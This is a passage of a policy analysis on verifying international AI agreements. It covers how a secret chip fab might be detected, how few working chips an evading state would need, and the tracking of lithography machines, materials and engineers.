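Even a good method of recognising fabs from above would produce many false leads. Suppose a country has 5,000 factories of about the right size and one is a secret fab. An image analyst who wrongly suspects only 1 per cent of the others will still have about 50 false leads. Someone then has to visit each suspected factory or find out what it has been buying.

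A fab's function is therefore likely to stay hidden longer than its location, but not as long as in the Cold War if the verifier has access to sales records. Its output would stay hidden longest, because yield is no more visible from outside than it was in 1970.

### How little an evader might need

A secret fab need not work like a commercial one, although the comparison so far has assumed that it would try to. A government that badly wants the chips can keep funding a plant where only 2 per cent of them work, even though a company would close it. The 771 Institute and the Soviet pilot lines supplied missile and radar programmes despite low yields, while the rest of their industries failed. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to get round an agreement.

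How many chips would matter depends on the agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year as a serious violation when it calculates the cost of inspections. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the H100. The simple yield model from the first section gives the number of wafers a state would need for 10,000 perfect ones, and the time a small line starting 1,000 wafers a month would take to supply them:

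| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield | Good chips per wafer | Wafers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 27 | 370 | 11 days |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.1 | 9,100 | 9 months |
| 1.0 | 0.03% | 0.02 | 500,000 | 41 years |

The middle row is strong evidence that bad yields don't rule out a secret fab. Even if each wafer cost $100,000, several times the commercial price, 9,100 of them would cost less than a twentieth as much as building a large fab. The line would handle only a small fraction of a commercial fab's wafers, so it could also be far smaller than the plant in the first table. The state could do better than in the model, because many imperfect chips are still usable.

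This argument has limits. The bottom row has only twice as many defects as the middle one, but that would make the project hopeless, and a state could not know beforehand which row it would end up in. A small line needs at least one of nearly every type of machine, including the hardest to get. It would also process few wafers to learn from, a problem that kept Soviet yields low for years.

The missile precedent is also weaker than it looks. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the 200 chips in a guidance computer have a combined area of 8 square centimetres, about the same as a single H100, so 10,000 H100s take about as much silicon as 10,000 missile computers. But a speck of dust that would ruin only one of the missile computer's small chips can ruin an entire H100.

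A state that needed only 10,000 chips would also have easier ways to get them, such as smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, as the amount of computing that matters falls, hidden data centres would escape detection sooner than hidden fabs, because the data centres would be smaller.

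In the early years of an agreement, a verifier should probably worry more about existing chips than about a secret fab. But AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a hoard collected before the agreement would wear out or become outdated, while a secret fab could keep making replacements. The fab therefore becomes more dangerous the longer the agreement lasts, and could eventually be the greater concern.

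### What verification proposals say

Most proposals deal with undeclared fabs only briefly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists three measures against them: using satellites and other national intelligence to look for construction, monitoring what fab suppliers sell, and challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand access to a suspicious site. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) combines watching for new fabs with controls on machines and materials such as silicon wafers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that countries could detect each other's new fabs through the supply chain for lithography equipment. It counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below.

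Scher and Thiergart go furthest. In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they judge that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. They make this judgement in a two-line note beside a proposal that intelligence agencies search for unregistered plants. Their reasons, given elsewhere in the report, are that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, that tracking EUV machines would probably prevent covert production for years, and that few people have the necessary skills.

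Scher and Thiergart base their case on how concentrated the chip industry is now. None of these grounds comes from the Third Front or the Soviet chip industry. Their historical examples are nuclear treaties such as START, which let American and Russian inspectors watch the gates of each other's missile factories.

CoCom tried to control a 250-page list of goods from many countries, whereas EUV machines come from one company. Soviet attempts to buy whole chip factories showed how hard it was to build an entire supply chain alone.

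The historical record gives less reason to rely on whistleblowers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. However, someone inside a secret fab would be reporting their own government rather than a company. Most residents of the Soviet nuclear cities kept quiet for decades, and the informants who mattered, such as Icarus and Vetrov, defected or spied at great risk. Wasil and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, but inspectors can do that only at plants they know about.

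Building a secret supply chain is also harder than building one secret fab on top of a legal supply chain, and Scher and Thiergart's phrase refers to the harder task. In a later draft treaty, Scher and colleagues also call the chain hard to replicate in secret, but they add China's emerging domestic industry as a caveat. That caveat matters more now than when Scher and Thiergart published their report in November 2024, because engineers have since finished the Shenzhen prototype and Aishengna has started making less advanced lithography machines in Shanghai. Neither the prototype nor Aishengna's machines can yet support a secret fab for frontier chips. Scher and Thiergart's judgement therefore still looks right for the next few years, but the strongest reason for it, ASML's monopoly, is also the one most likely to disappear.

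*The Closing Window* (2026) considers it unlikely in the near term that someone will invent a way to make AI chips without a massive fab, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### Tracking machines, materials and people

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the fab onward than search for secret data centres. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and many ordinary buildings use more. MIRI's *Summary* of the report gives the same advice, because many data centres do not train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

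Only part of this reasoning applies to fabs, because a large fab is much easier to see. But a building is still an ambiguous clue. A lithography machine is a clearer one because it has hardly any use except printing chips. A verifier who finds that one is missing knows what kind of plant to look for, even without knowing where it is. Icarus's report of mining equipment going to Krasnoyarsk was a similar lead. He misjudged its purpose, a mistake that is less likely with a lithography machine.

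Figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI show that advanced AI chips are much easier to trace through sales records than through the buildings that house them. Of 20.2 million such chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It could place only 15 per cent in specific buildings. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since Epoch AI had looked only for large data centres, and nearly all the owners were companies with no reason to hide.

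Nuclear inspectors have had a similar experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally concentrated on sites that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* examines the four countries where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's routine procedures did not produce the first lead in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began investigating mainly or only because of tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers granted after the 1991 Gulf War. These are only the cases that came to light, so they have the same selection problem as the Cold War plants.

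Paperwork helped inspectors once they had a suspicion. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought some material to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the material's purpose as filtering acid.

Materials are nevertheless the least certain of the three things to track. A fab uses up chemicals, gases and wafers every day, so the operators of a secret one would have to keep buying them for as long as it ran. But ordinary chip plants use most of the same supplies, and Scher and Thiergart doubt whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Wasil and colleagues recommend using customs records to follow equipment and materials, but those records don't cover what a country makes for itself.

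The same gap threatens equipment tracking. ASML can tell a verifier where it has delivered its machines, but nobody outside China can say where Aishengna's have gone. Once a country makes its own chipmaking machines, inspectors would need access to the factories that build them as well as to the fabs. Scher and colleagues are already stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips, because a country could join their treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

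People can also reveal a hidden fab, because they can be interviewed and their colleagues can notice when they disappear. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research and groups them partly by whether they would expose covert projects. But extending such checks to chip engineers would intrude on many innocent people, and in Europe the privacy laws that already constrain ASML would stand in the way.

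Searching for buildings is still useful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence to show the broad shape of a state's investments in computing and power, which could help inspectors decide what purchases to question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks on how states use AI chips, so that a failure in one does not defeat the whole system. For fabs, the independence of the checks matters as much as their number, because two sales records from the same supplier may both omit the same machine, while a sales record and a satellite photograph can fail for different reasons.
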